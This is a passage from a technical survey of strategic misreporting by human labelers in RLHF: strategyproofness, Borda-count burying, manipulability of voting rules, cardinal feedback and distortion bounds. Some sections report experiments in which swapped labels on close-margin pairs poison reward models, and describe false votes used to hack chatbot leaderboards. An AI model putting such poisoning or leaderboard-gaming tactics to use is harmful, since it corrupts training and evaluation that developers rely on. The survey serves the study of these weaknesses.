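up to a constant and a logarithmic term. Here $d$ is the number of features, and $\kappa_i$ is large if the labeler's comparisons cover some possible behaviors poorly. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The coverage requirement is stricter than usual, because a false report could lead to almost any behavior, and the data must therefore pin down the labeler's preferences about all of them.

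A labeler may still gain a little by exaggerating under this method, because overstating a weight while keeping its sign makes estimation error less likely to reverse that sign. This does no harm, since Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their guarantee on total utility still holds when labelers do this.

That guarantee limits the loss to roughly $\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$, with the second term again multiplied by a measure of coverage. The first term covers the difference between the median and the mean, which shrinks as labelers are added if opinions are spread symmetrically around the mean, but may not if they aren't. If 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it +4, the mean is +1, but the median stays at −1 however many labelers join, so a mild majority overrides an intense minority, as it does with medians of ratings.

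The box assumption is also hard to satisfy with text. A response can't be as brief and as thorough as possible at the same time, so a developer has to trade one for the other. The right trade depends on the size of the medians as well as their signs, so the proof no longer applies.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) considers strict strategyproofness too restrictive and adopts a weaker requirement. It assumes that each group cares only about how often the model gives the group's favorite answer. Under its method, groups do best by naming that favorite truthfully. They may still misreport the rest of their ranking, but the paper bounds what they can gain by doing so.

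### Pooling everyone's comparisons

Most reward model training fits a single set of scores to all the comparisons without tracking who gave which label. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that this doesn't recover a neutral "human preference", because the scores also depend on who judged what and on the loss function. The survey adds that pooling comparisons can give labelers reasons to misreport.

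Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under certain conditions it doesn't. Let $\mu_z$ be the share of labels on question $z$ that favor the first of two responses, and $\alpha_z$ the difference between the responses' features. When training with the Bradley-Terry loss has settled, the pooled gaps $g_z$ satisfy

$$\sum_z (\mu_z - \sigma(g_z))\,\alpha_z = 0$$

where each question counts in proportion to how often it occurs. The model's predicted probabilities may be too high on one question and too low on another, but the errors cancel out when weighted by the features. If people's utilities depend on those same features, the errors also cancel out in everyone's utility. So if the deployed model picks each response with its predicted probability, it is worth as much to every person as a system that answers each question by drawing a labeler at random and copying that labeler's choice.

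Suppose labelers are firm, meaning they always pick the response they prefer. If three out of five prefer A, the equivalent system gives A 60% of the time. Each labeler controls only a fifth of the vote on each question, and uses it best by voting for the response they prefer. Answering honestly is then the best strategy on every question, so the procedure is strategyproof.

If labelers instead choose probabilistically, as the Bradley-Terry model describes, the same formula rewards exaggeration. A labeler who chooses A 60% of the time contributes 12 percentage points to A's share, but could contribute 20 by always choosing it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that scaling up one's reported preferences always helps, so no report is optimal. The benefit levels off, though, because a labeler can contribute at most one full vote on each question. If every labeler exaggerates this far, the outcome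 is the same as under the strategyproof vote.

The difference between the two cases is small when labelers almost always pick the response they prefer, and it shrinks exponentially with the strength of each labeler's preference on the question they find closest. If everyone picks their preferred response at least 95% of the time, even on that question, the difference is at most about 5% of the average distance between two responses' features. At 99%, the bound is about 1%. Adding a penalty to keep the scores small shifts the result a little further from the vote.

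### Why the two results agree

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that one labeler can ruin the outcome of training on comparisons, while Wojtowicz and colleagues show that such training can be strategyproof. Both papers assume that utilities are weighted sums of known features, but the papers differ on almost everything else.

When a developer estimates each labeler's weights separately and adds them up, a consistent labeler's weights can become very large or shift to a feature that happens to decide the result. In pooled training, the same labeler supplies a fixed share of the labels on each question, however consistent their answers are.

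The two papers also disagree about what counts as an honest answer. For Kleine Buening and colleagues, a labeler who leans 60–40 toward A is honest only if they choose A about 60% of the time. They chose this definition to avoid confusing manipulation with labelers correcting their own mistakes. But few others would call a labeler dishonest for thinking carefully and always picking A. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' strategyproof case, always picking A counts as honest, which removes the only way to exaggerate.

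One labeler's influence also depends on how the developer uses the scores. The algorithm in Kleine Buening and colleagues' central example always chooses the answer with the highest total, so a small change in the reports can replace one answer with another everywhere. Wojtowicz and colleagues' model reproduces vote shares, so one labeler's change of vote shifts the probabilities by only that labeler's share. Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider questions with only two possible responses, whereas the lower bound of $(k-1)/k$ comes from choices among many.

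The results are also consistent about how strategyproofness can hurt performance. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that a strategyproof method must sometimes do badly, and in the worst case the strategyproof vote does as badly as random dictatorship.

Real training resembles neither model closely. Developers usually pool the comparisons, as Wojtowicz and colleagues assume, but then train a language model to get high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its starting behavior. Suppose the language model starts equally likely to give A or B, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty. After training, the probability of A is $\sigma(g/\beta)$. If labelers favor A by 60–40, the trained model gives A 60% of the time with $\beta = 1$, as in the theory, and 98% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$.

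On an isolated question with two responses, a labeler still does best by voting for the response they prefer. But the errors on different questions no longer cancel out, so a labeler may be able to gain on one question by giving a false answer to another that shares its features. With three or more responses, choosing the highest pooled score can amount to a Borda count, a rule that scores each response by how often labelers rank others below it. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that this rule gives labelers a reason to misreport.

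The guarantee also requires each question to be as common in training as in deployment. Volunteer feedback is unlikely to meet this condition, because volunteers who answer comparison requests write their own prompts. The guarantee also covers only the features in the analysis. If training changes how the model represents responses, or if people care about something the features omit, the guarantee is only approximate.

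### How small differences become full votes

A comparison prevents labelers from exaggerating, but it also inflates small differences, because a slightly better response gets the same label as a much better one. A small and irrelevant advantage can therefore decide the label.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this with four open-weight language models as judges. They took pairs of responses from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that several chatbots had answered, and recorded which response each judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing response in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style, with instructions not to change any facts or correct any errors. The researchers counted a flip if the judge then preferred the rewritten response.

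About 35% of the preferences flipped when judges compared the two responses directly, but only about 9% flipped when they scored each response separately from 1 to 7. The three styles had nearly the same effect on average, and the results were similar for small and large judges. Judges saw each pair in both orders, so a habit of favoring the first response can't explain the difference.

These flips aren't all errors, since MT-Bench has no correct answers and a rewritten response may be clearer. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with formatting instructions that a program could check, such as using bullet points or writing exactly three paragraphs. They made the responses that broke the instructions more assertive and left the correct ones unchanged. In direct comparisons, judges then picked the correct response much less often, especially if the other one had broken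 only one or two of the three instructions. When judges scored each response separately, they stayed about as accurate.

In the same dataset, when two responses followed the instructions equally well, judges who scored them separately gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. When judges compared the two directly, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, even though the prompt allowed ties, and otherwise chose based on style.

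Even when labelers do their best and don't exaggerate, whoever writes the responses can gain an advantage by making them more assertive. Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive, and those chatbots rose sharply in a ranking built from comparisons but moved less in one built from scores. In training, the language model writes the responses, so a reward model that has learned to favor a confident tone will teach it to sound confident.

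The experiments covered only AI judges, three styles and one main criterion, and they don't establish that people would flip as often. The students in Kreutzer and colleagues' study, for example, agreed with one another about as little when comparing as when rating. AI judges can also contradict themselves. Tripathi and colleagues found that, with one Llama 3 model as judge, about 11% of the samples they checked contained a cycle, in which A beat B, B beat C, and A failed to beat C. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, so the reward model has to treat part of it as noise.

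The preferences behind people's labels may also be weak. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online workers to compare pairs of chatbot responses and explain some of their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. The workers did not object in 91% of these cases, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response.

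The participants had seen the responses side by side only once. About a third of their explanations still matched the original choice, so some participants may have remembered more than they reported. The swap came after they had chosen, so it didn't affect the label itself. But many of these choices were probably close calls, and a reward model would have counted each as a full vote.

### How many false labels it takes to weaken a reward model

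Labelers can't exaggerate in a single comparison, so one who wants more influence there has to lie about which response is better. To measure how well reward models withstand false labels, Wu trained two, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on about 160,000 human comparisons after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the pairs. He then measured the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, on about 8,500 pairs with their original labels.

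The smaller model's margin fell to half its original size when about 16% of the labels were swapped, and the larger model's did so at about 33%. Wu suggests that bigger models may tolerate more corruption, though two models can't establish a trend. The swaps added to existing noise, since researchers agreed with this dataset's labelers only about 63% of the time.

The share of test pairs that the smaller model ranked correctly fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%. The drop was small because random errors shrink the score gaps without changing which option is ahead, until they reach half of the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if people prefer A to B 90% of the time, the score gap between them is 2.2. Swapping 16% of the labels at random reduces A's share to 77% and the gap to 1.2, but A is still ahead.

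By this measure, a single labeler who contributes 1% of the data can do little damage even by reversing every answer. But a strategic labeler wouldn't choose pairs at random. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal nearly disappeared in both models. The smaller model reversed about 40% of its original preferences, almost as many as when half of all labels were false. Swapping the 30% with the largest margins reversed only 23% of that model's preferences.

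This is surprising, because a false label on an easy pair contradicts the model's prediction more strongly and so causes a larger update. Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute a disproportionate share of what the model learns. False labels are also hardest to recognize on close pairs, because honest labelers often disagree about them.

Smaller margins made the reward models worse at choosing between responses. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, had the damaged models pick the best, and used the undamaged model to check their picks. The more false labels a model had trained on, the less its picks improved on random ones, and with half of the labels swapped they didn't improve on them. Yet every damaged model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress.

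Statistical tests could detect false labels even at a rate of 10%, but they required either several reward models trained on each version of the data or a reference model known to be clean, and developers rarely have either.

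## Rankings and the misreporting of order

Labelers can produce comparisons faster by ranking several answers at once. OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human feedback. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, and the reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

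### From one ranking to many comparisons

A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, because it puts every pair in order. Four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. When OpenAI's team shuffled all of these into one dataset, the reward model overfit after a single pass, because comparisons from the same ranking are closely related and each response appears in $K-1$ of them. The team therefore kept each prompt's comparisons together in one training step and averaged their losses:

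$$-\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2} \sum_{(w,l)} \ln \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

The sum covers every pair in the ranking, where $s_w$ is the score of the higher-ranked response and $s_l$ is the score of the lower-ranked one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that averaging keeps prompts with more responses from dominating the loss. A labeler who ranks nine responses supplies six times as many comparisons as one who ranks four, and without averaging would carry far more weight.

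A developer can also fit the ranking as a whole with the Plackett-Luce model, which treats it as a series of choices. The labeler picks the best answer, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If the answers, from best to worst, have scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$, the probability of the ranking is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_{i+1}} + \dots + e^{s_K}}$$

With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

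Full rankings now seem less common. In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues describe pairwise comparison as the typical format and note that developers often convert rankings into pairs. The problems below can still arise with separately collected pairs if they cover three or more answers to the same prompt.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

An answer's Borda count is the number of times labelers rank another answer below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda count if labelers compare every pair equally often and the model can give each answer any score.

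Let $p(a,c)$ be the share of labelers who prefer answer $a$ to answer $c$. When training has minimized the loss, each answer's score satisfies

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma(s_a - s_c) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

The right side is the answer's Borda count divided by the number of labelers, and the left side is the model's prediction of that quantity. Adding ½ to both sides, for an imaginary comparison of the answer with itself, turns the left side into $f(s_a)$, where $f(t) = \sum_c \sigma(t - s_c)$ is the same function for every answer. Because $f$ always increases, a higher Borda count means a higher score.

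If all labelers rank the same answers, they compare every pair equally often. The other condition is less realistic, because a reward model's scores can't all be set freely, so the Borda count only approximates how real reward models rank answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features can even rank an answer below one that every labeler considers worse, which the Borda count never does.

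### Hidden differences between labelers

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the labeler is. They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the few who need the money.

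This can happen even when a majority prefers the answer with the highest average value. In another of their examples, 60% of people value answer X at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Answer Y is valued at 3 by 90% of people and at 1 by the others, none of whom like X. Everyone values answer Z at 2. X has the highest average value, at 6 against 2.8 for Y, and wins a majority vote against either alternative. But if ten such people rank the answers, Y gets 13 Borda points, X 12 and Z 5. Y wins because nobody ranks it last, while four people rank X last.

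Two of the six people who like X can make it win by falsely ranking Z above Y, which lowers Y to 11 points. Siththaranjan and colleagues use what voting theorists know about the Borda count to warn that labelers have such a motive to misreport, but they don't test whether labelers act on it.

One way to detect hidden context, such as whether a labeler was judging helpfulness or harmlessness, is to train a reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each response. In a test on data that mixed these two kinds of comparison, a standard reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on 25% of test prompts. Ranking responses by the low end of the predicted range reduced this to 13%, while helpfulness accuracy fell from 68% to 66%. However, a wide range can't show whether labelers disagree honestly or misreport. Using the low end could also make misreporting more effective,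 because it gives more weight to whoever judges a response most harshly.

### Burying a rival

Suppose the five labelers in the running example also rank a third answer, C, which they all find worthless. Honest rankings give A 8 points, B 7 and C 0. The two who prefer B can bury A, meaning that they rank it below C even though they think it is better:

| Labelers who bury A | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
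| None | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| One | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Both | 6 | 7 | 2 |

If one of the two labelers who prefer B to A lies about A and C, A and B tie, and if both do, B wins. They lie only about that pair and still report truthfully that they prefer B to A. When both lie, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores imply that 58% of labelers prefer B to A, although only 40% of the labels comparing the two rank B above A.

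The third answer lets labelers exaggerate how strongly they prefer one answer to another. A labeler's ballot puts A and B one point apart if they are next to each other and two points apart if C is between them. With nine answers the gap can reach eight points, so one labeler who ranks B first and A last cancels out eight who rank A just above B. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed that pooled comparisons can work as a strategyproof vote on questions with two responses, but once a third is added, labelers can gain by misreporting. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' example, a labeler did something similar by pretending to love headings, a feature that nobody cared about.

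The result also depends on the formula. Under the Plackett-Luce model, B moves slightly ahead if just one labeler buries A, with a 48% chance of being ranked first against 45% for A. If the developer instead takes a majority vote on each pair before training, A still beats B and C by three votes to two, even when both labelers bury it. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects take such votes, and that this amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority votes they win. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that labelers can still manipulate this rule in other cases.

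In the running example, burying selects B, the answer with the higher average honest grade. The two labelers' false order conveyed the intensity that an honest ranking leaves out. Manipulation by labelers therefore doesn't necessarily make a procedure's results worse.

*The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men* (Lehtinen, 2007) found this pattern in simulated Borda elections with three candidates and 201 voters. As in Lehtinen's simulations of approval voting, voters acted strategically on noisy information. The candidate with the highest total utility won more often than when everyone voted honestly, because voters were more likely to rank a candidate dishonestly low if they strongly disliked that candidate. The benefit was largest when supporters of some candidates tended to feel more strongly than supporters of others, and it didn't require every type of voter to be strategic.

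Burying can also make the answer that everyone considers worst win. Suppose three labelers rank four answers. Each has a different favorite, and all agree that the fourth answer is the worst. If each of them ranks that answer second to lower the scores of the other two favorites, it gets 6 points and wins, because no other answer can get more than 5.

Even when the worst answer doesn't win, burying damages the data. In the running example, C rises from 0 points to 2, and two of the five labels now rank it above A. A reward model may then give higher scores to other answers that share C's faults. Exaggerated ratings of A and B would not have changed C's score, except possibly through shared parameters.

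### How often groups can manipulate each rule

*Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) simulates elections to measure how often a group of voters could get a result they all preferred by voting insincerely. It compares the Borda count, approval voting, evaluative voting and five other rules. Under plurality, each voter picks one candidate. Two-round runoff holds a second vote between the top two. Hare, also known as instant-runoff voting, repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, while Coombs eliminates the one with the most last places. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad.

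The preferences came from three sources. One model placed voters and candidates at random in a space of political issues, and voters preferred whoever was closest. Another drew every voter's utilities at random. The third source was a US election survey, in which people had rated politicians from 0 to 100 between 1968 and 2008. Besides looking for any successful strategy, Green-Armytage tested two simple ones separately: burying the honest winner, and "compromising", which means raising a challenger. These are the results for the survey data with three candidates:

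| Rule | Any strategy | Burying only | Compromising only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coombs | 66% | 65% | 0% |
| Evaluative voting | 59% | 45% | 22% |
| Approval voting | 58% | 50% | 22% |
| Borda count | 55% | 30% | 20% |
| Plurality | 29% | 0% | 29% |
| Minimax | 28% | 21% | 1% |
| Hare | 3% | 0% | 2% |
| Two-round runoff | 3% | 0% | 2% |

The same four rules were usually the most vulnerable with the other data sources, and Hare was the least vulnerable overall. Burying can't work under Hare because a voter's lower rankings count only after their higher choices have been eliminated. In the survey data, every rule became easier to manipulate as the number of candidates grew. With six candidates, groups could manipulate 92% of Borda elections and 22% of Hare elections.

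Switching from ratings to rankings therefore offers little protection against organized groups if the developer combines the rankings by Borda count, although their members then have to report a false order. By contrast, under evaluative voting, Green-Armytage counts any lowered rating as burying, even if the voter's order stays truthful.

His figures measure how often manipulation is possible, not how often it happens or how much harm it does. He assumes that a group knows how everyone else will vote and acts together, and that its opponents don't respond. Most of the elections also had far more voters than a labeling panel has. But even with nine voters, three candidates and random preferences, a group could manipulate the Borda count 59% of the time and Hare 14%.

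Green-Armytage also found the Borda count the most vulnerable to candidates who enter a race only to change who wins. The equivalent for a reward model is an extra answer in the set. If the set includes a slightly worse copy of B, which every labeler ranks directly below B, then B beats A by 12 points to 11, even though everyone ranks honestly. Halpern and colleagues note that language models often produce near-copies, and describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbors.

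### What a labeler has to know

A labeler needs more information to bury a rival than to exaggerate a rating. In Núñez and Laslier's model of large elections, a strategic rater gives the maximum to every answer with a positive $g_i$, a coefficient that reflects the rater's values and the likely ties. A labeler ranking three answers must assign 2, 1 and 0 points once each, so the best strategy is to rank the answers in order of $g_i$.

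If every tie between answers is equally likely, a labeler's best strategy is to rank them honestly. A labeler who has no idea which answers are in contention should therefore rank them truthfully, but would still exaggerate on a rating form.

Burying a rival helps a labeler only if a tie between the labeler's favorite and that rival is much more likely than a tie involving the bad answer. One of the labelers who strongly prefer B values B at 7, A at 3 and C at 0. If the two ties involving C are equally likely, this labeler gains from burying A when a tie between A and B is more than 3.25 times as likely as either of them. A labeler who values A at 6, B at 5 and C at 0 gains from burying B only when the tie between A and B is more than 16 times as likely. People with strong preferences therefore have a reason to bury at lower levels of confidence, which helps explain Lehtinen's result. With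 only five labelers, the exact thresholds would differ.

Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, tested how people use information about other voters. They had committees of three rank four options by Borda count and paid each member according to which option won. Members who knew only their own payoffs ranked honestly 75% of the time, while those who also had information about the others did so 31% of the time. Many of the false rankings didn't aim for the best possible result, and some seemed meant to secure a second choice. When informed members could see the others' actual votes, about half of those who could improve the result by lying did so.

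Complete ignorance is rare, however, and partial information may be enough. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. The networks manipulated the Borda count easily with limited information about the other voters, but had much less success against instant-runoff voting. Green-Armytage's results also suggest that a labeler doesn't need an elaborate plan. In about 97% of the Borda elections that a group could manipulate, ranking the challenger first and the honest winner last was enough.

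Labelers who rank all the answers together can guess from reading them which ones are in contention. If two are good and the third is nonsense, the two good ones are probably in contention, so ranking the nonsense second seems safe. Labelers who see A and C as a separate pair may not know that B exists, and so have no reason to lie about C.

Comparing models in separate pairs offers less protection against false votes when the same models keep reappearing, as on leaderboards that rank chatbots by users' votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) uses real leaderboard data to show that false votes on pairs that exclude a favored model can still raise its Bradley-Terry rank. The leaderboard hides the models' names, but voters can often identify the models from their responses.

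## What is lost when intensity is not recorded

Someone who compares or ranks responses can't overstate a preference in a single judgment, but they can't report a strong one either. A fix for dangerous medical advice and a fix for a clumsy sentence are each recorded as one win. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that a developer who collects only such data can't always pick the best model, even if the labels are all honest and unlimited in number.

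### Two developers with the same data

Suppose two models respond differently to only two prompts. The first model gives the better answer to a medical question, and the second writes the better cover letter. Labelers compare the responses, and each model wins once.

Suppose one developer cares more about the medical question and another cares more about the cover letter, but they agree on which response to each prompt is better. Their comparisons are then identical, so an algorithm that uses only comparisons has to recommend the same model to both, and that model is wrong for one of them. More comparisons don't help, because the developers would agree on all of them.

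This proof applies to every training method that uses only comparisons, but it doesn't show how often such methods fail. An algorithm that can't be right for every possible developer may still be right for most of them, for example if the model with the most wins usually also has the most important wins.

Tradeoffs between prompts do come up in training. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test examples while they trained a model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples was higher than before training. DPO had traded higher loss on these examples for lower loss on others, without any information about which mattered more.

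The proof also assumes that labels always match the labeler's preference. Bradley-Terry training doesn't assume this, and infers intensity from how consistently labelers choose. Whitfill and Slocum object that people would reject an obvious spelling mistake almost as reliably as dangerous medical advice, even though the advice is far more harmful. They add that most datasets compare each pair only once, which is too few times to measure consistency directly.

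### Asking what a better response is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labelers to pick the better response and state the most they would pay to get it instead of the other one. For part of the dataset, labelers instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

Let $w_i$ be the amount a labeler states for pair $i$, and let $g_i$ be the reward model's score for the better response minus its score for the worse one. Training then minimizes

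$$\sum_i (g_i - w_i)^2$$

When raters state how much better one response is than another, a reward model can be trained so that the gap between its two scores matches that amount, instead of being trained only on which response won. In one of Whitfill and Slocum's examples, one model fixes a medical error, an improvement worth 100, and its rival improves two other responses by 0.2 each. The rival wins two of the three prompts, but the first model has the larger total improvement, 100 to 0.4.

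Whitfill and Slocum prove that this method always finds the best available model if the data cover every prompt and every pair of responses and an extra dollar is always worth the same. The proof assumes that labelers report their true amounts, but squared error doesn't limit how far a labeler can widen the gap between two responses by stating a larger amount.

The CardinalPrefs dataset contains more than 25,000 judgments. The response pairs came from an Anthropic dataset and from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on the responses of anonymous chatbots. Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, made the judgments for about $15 an hour. They reported that naming an amount took roughly 6% to 10% longer than only picking a response. On a small set of shared items, they agreed about 67% of the time.

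The amounts look sensible. In a randomly drawn example of a high value, a labeler valued the difference between a full answer about data structures and a response containing only a spreadsheet error code at 6.34. In an example of a low value, the difference between two accurate descriptions of the nuclear family was valued at 0.13. A model trained on the amounts also predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons. The first model had the advantage of being trained on the kind of number it had to predict, but that training could not have helped much if the amounts were pure noise.

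Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong because the amounts cluster more tightly around the middle than its logistic curve implies. This argument is less convincing because the curve describes how judgments of one pair vary and doesn't imply any particular spread of amounts across different pairs.

### Whether the amounts improve training

The cleanest of the three experiments used two models that differed on only three prompts. Labelers picked the better response to each prompt, named an amount, and then said which model they preferred overall. Training could only adjust how much weight each model received. In a setting this simple, DPO favors the model that wins more prompts, while the cardinal version of DPO, which trains on the stated amounts, favors the one with the larger total amount.

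Cardinal training favored the model that the labeler preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO did so in 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which cardinal training was right in 44 and DPO in 16, with both counted as right when the labeler was indifferent. Counting wins was therefore usually enough, but when the strength of preferences led to a different choice, that choice was nearly always right.

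The true advantage may be somewhat smaller than these figures. The same labelers supplied the amounts and the overall verdict, so they may have tried to make the two agree. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising.

In their second experiment, Whitfill and Slocum used an existing reward model in place of human preferences. Cardinal training used the exact difference between two responses' scores, while DPO used only which score was higher. The cardinally trained model reached a 50% higher average score on new responses, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. Its advantage came from pairs with medium and large differences. They conclude that cardinal feedback, meaning judgments that record intensity as a number, would be worth collecting even if a developer could collect only a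 tenth as much of it. But these labels had no errors, and the same reward model produced the labels and judged the results, so the experiment shows what perfect measurements of intensity could achieve.

The third experiment used the real amounts. The first five rows below show how often each model ranked the better of two responses higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style.

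| Measure | DPO | Cardinal training |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

These results fit the theory. Cardinal training got about as many pairs right as DPO, but more of the valuable ones. It did worse on style, which a developer who cares about style would see as a loss.

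The evidence is weak, though. On differences of substance, both models got fewer than 50% of the pairs right, which is worse than chance. The style figures equal six ninths and five ninths, so they may come from very few pairs. Both models also lost the great majority of their contests with GPT-4. The results depended heavily on how strongly training held the model to its starting behavior. With the loosest constraint, the model from cardinal training got 65% of all pairs right and the DPO model got 50%, while with the tightest, both got 34%. The two methods scored about equally on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

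Labelers in these experiments named hypothetical amounts for a better response and paid nothing. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found real and hypothetical payments to be broadly similar, but a labeler who wants to sway a model can name a large hypothetical amount without having to pay it. Their labelers had no such motive. They earned an hourly wage and a bonus for agreeing with others, which gave them a reason to name typical amounts. The experiments therefore support recording intensity when labelers report it in good faith, but don't show what happens when labelers misreport it.

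The method also aims to capture a single preference, which Whitfill and Slocum take to be the developer's. Labelers stand in for the developer. To put the labelers' amounts on a common scale, Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation. If labelers had different values, this rescaling could make one labeler's weak preferences count as much as another's strong ones.

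### When the users themselves disagree

A developer with many users may want the response with the highest average utility. Researchers measure how far a procedure falls short of this by its distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the procedure delivers. In the running example, the five labelers' honest grades average 4.8 for A and 5.8 for B. A majority vote picks A, so the distortion is 5.8/4.8, or about 1.2.

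The same three-to-two vote could hide a much larger loss. Suppose the three who prefer A value it at 0.1 and B at 0, while the other two value B at 10 and A at 0. B now averages 4 and A averages 0.06, a ratio of about 67. Weakening the majority's preference further raises the ratio without limit while leaving the votes unchanged.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the loss has a limit if people with weak preferences sometimes choose the response they like less. They assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a user picks response $x$ over response $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x) - u(y)))$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. At a $\beta$ of 4.6, a user picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99% of cases. They also assume that each user makes one comparison and that the number of users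 grows without limit.

Suppose that 187 of 1,000 users value A at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 813 value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. With $\beta$ at 4.6, the first group picks A over B 99% of the time, and the second group does so 39% of the time. Together they pick A over B 50% of the time, and they split evenly between every other pair of responses too.

A's average utility is 0.187, while each of the others averages 0.081. But nothing in the data distinguishes A, so no procedure can do better than choosing at random. With ten responses, a random choice has an average utility of 0.092, and A's is 2.0 times as high. With a hundred responses, A's is 2.3 times as high.

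The loss arises because the probability curve flattens out. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the choice probability only about four times as far from 50%. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with enough responses, no procedure can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

This is about 1.08 when $\beta$ is 1, 2.34 when it is 4.6, and 5 when it is 10. If each user makes several comparisons, a procedure might find A from patterns in individual users' answers. But the bound still applies to procedures, such as the Borda count, that rarely pick a response that loses to every other one.

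Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves exactly this bound. It looks for a mix of responses that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other mix. To see why this limits the loss, let $p$ be the share of users who pick $x$ over $y$, and let $\bar u$ be average utility. Straight lines drawn above the probability curve give

$$p - \frac{1}{2} \le \beta\left(L\,\bar u(x) - \ell\,\bar u(y)\right)$$

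Here $L$ is 1/4, the curve's slope at zero, and $\ell$ is its average slope between 0 and $\beta$. Let $x$ be the mix that NLHF finds and $y$ the mix with the highest average utility. Because $x$ wins at least half the time, the left side can't be negative, so $\bar u(y)/\bar u(x)$ is at most $L/\ell$. When $\beta$ is 4.6, $\ell$ is about 0.107 and the ratio is 2.34.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a reward model and then a language model to score well on it, has a weaker guarantee. If there is no limit on how far training can move the language model, RLHF picks the response with the highest Borda count. Its worst-case distortion is at most the square of the bound above, or about 5.5 when $\beta$ is 4.6. For large $\beta$, the worst-case distortion is at least about twice that bound.

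All of these guarantees depend on people choosing inconsistently when they care little. If everyone always picked the response they preferred, even slightly, $\beta$ would in effect be infinite and there would be no bound.

### Training that stays close to the starting model

RLHF usually keeps a language model near its starting behavior, which Gölz and colleagues show can make the loss far worse. In one of their constructions, with $\beta$ at 10, nearly everyone values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. About one user in 2,200 values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Almost all comparisons involve C.

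Most users nearly always pick C, whether the alternative is A or B, so A's small advantage over B barely shows up in the comparisons. The few users who love B are enough to give it the higher score. This does harm only if the model can't learn to give C, which scores highest. Suppose the starting model almost never gives C, and training can't move it far enough to change that. The choice is then effectively between A and B, and RLHF picks B, even though A's average utility of 0.1 is about 220 times B's, which is about 0.00045.

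In constructions like this one, the distortion grows exponentially with $\beta$, though this one gives a ratio of only about 2 at a $\beta$ of 4.6. The distortion has no limit if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues consider this a concern for Chatbot Arena, which fits the same formula to its votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often. NLHF keeps its original guarantee in all these cases.

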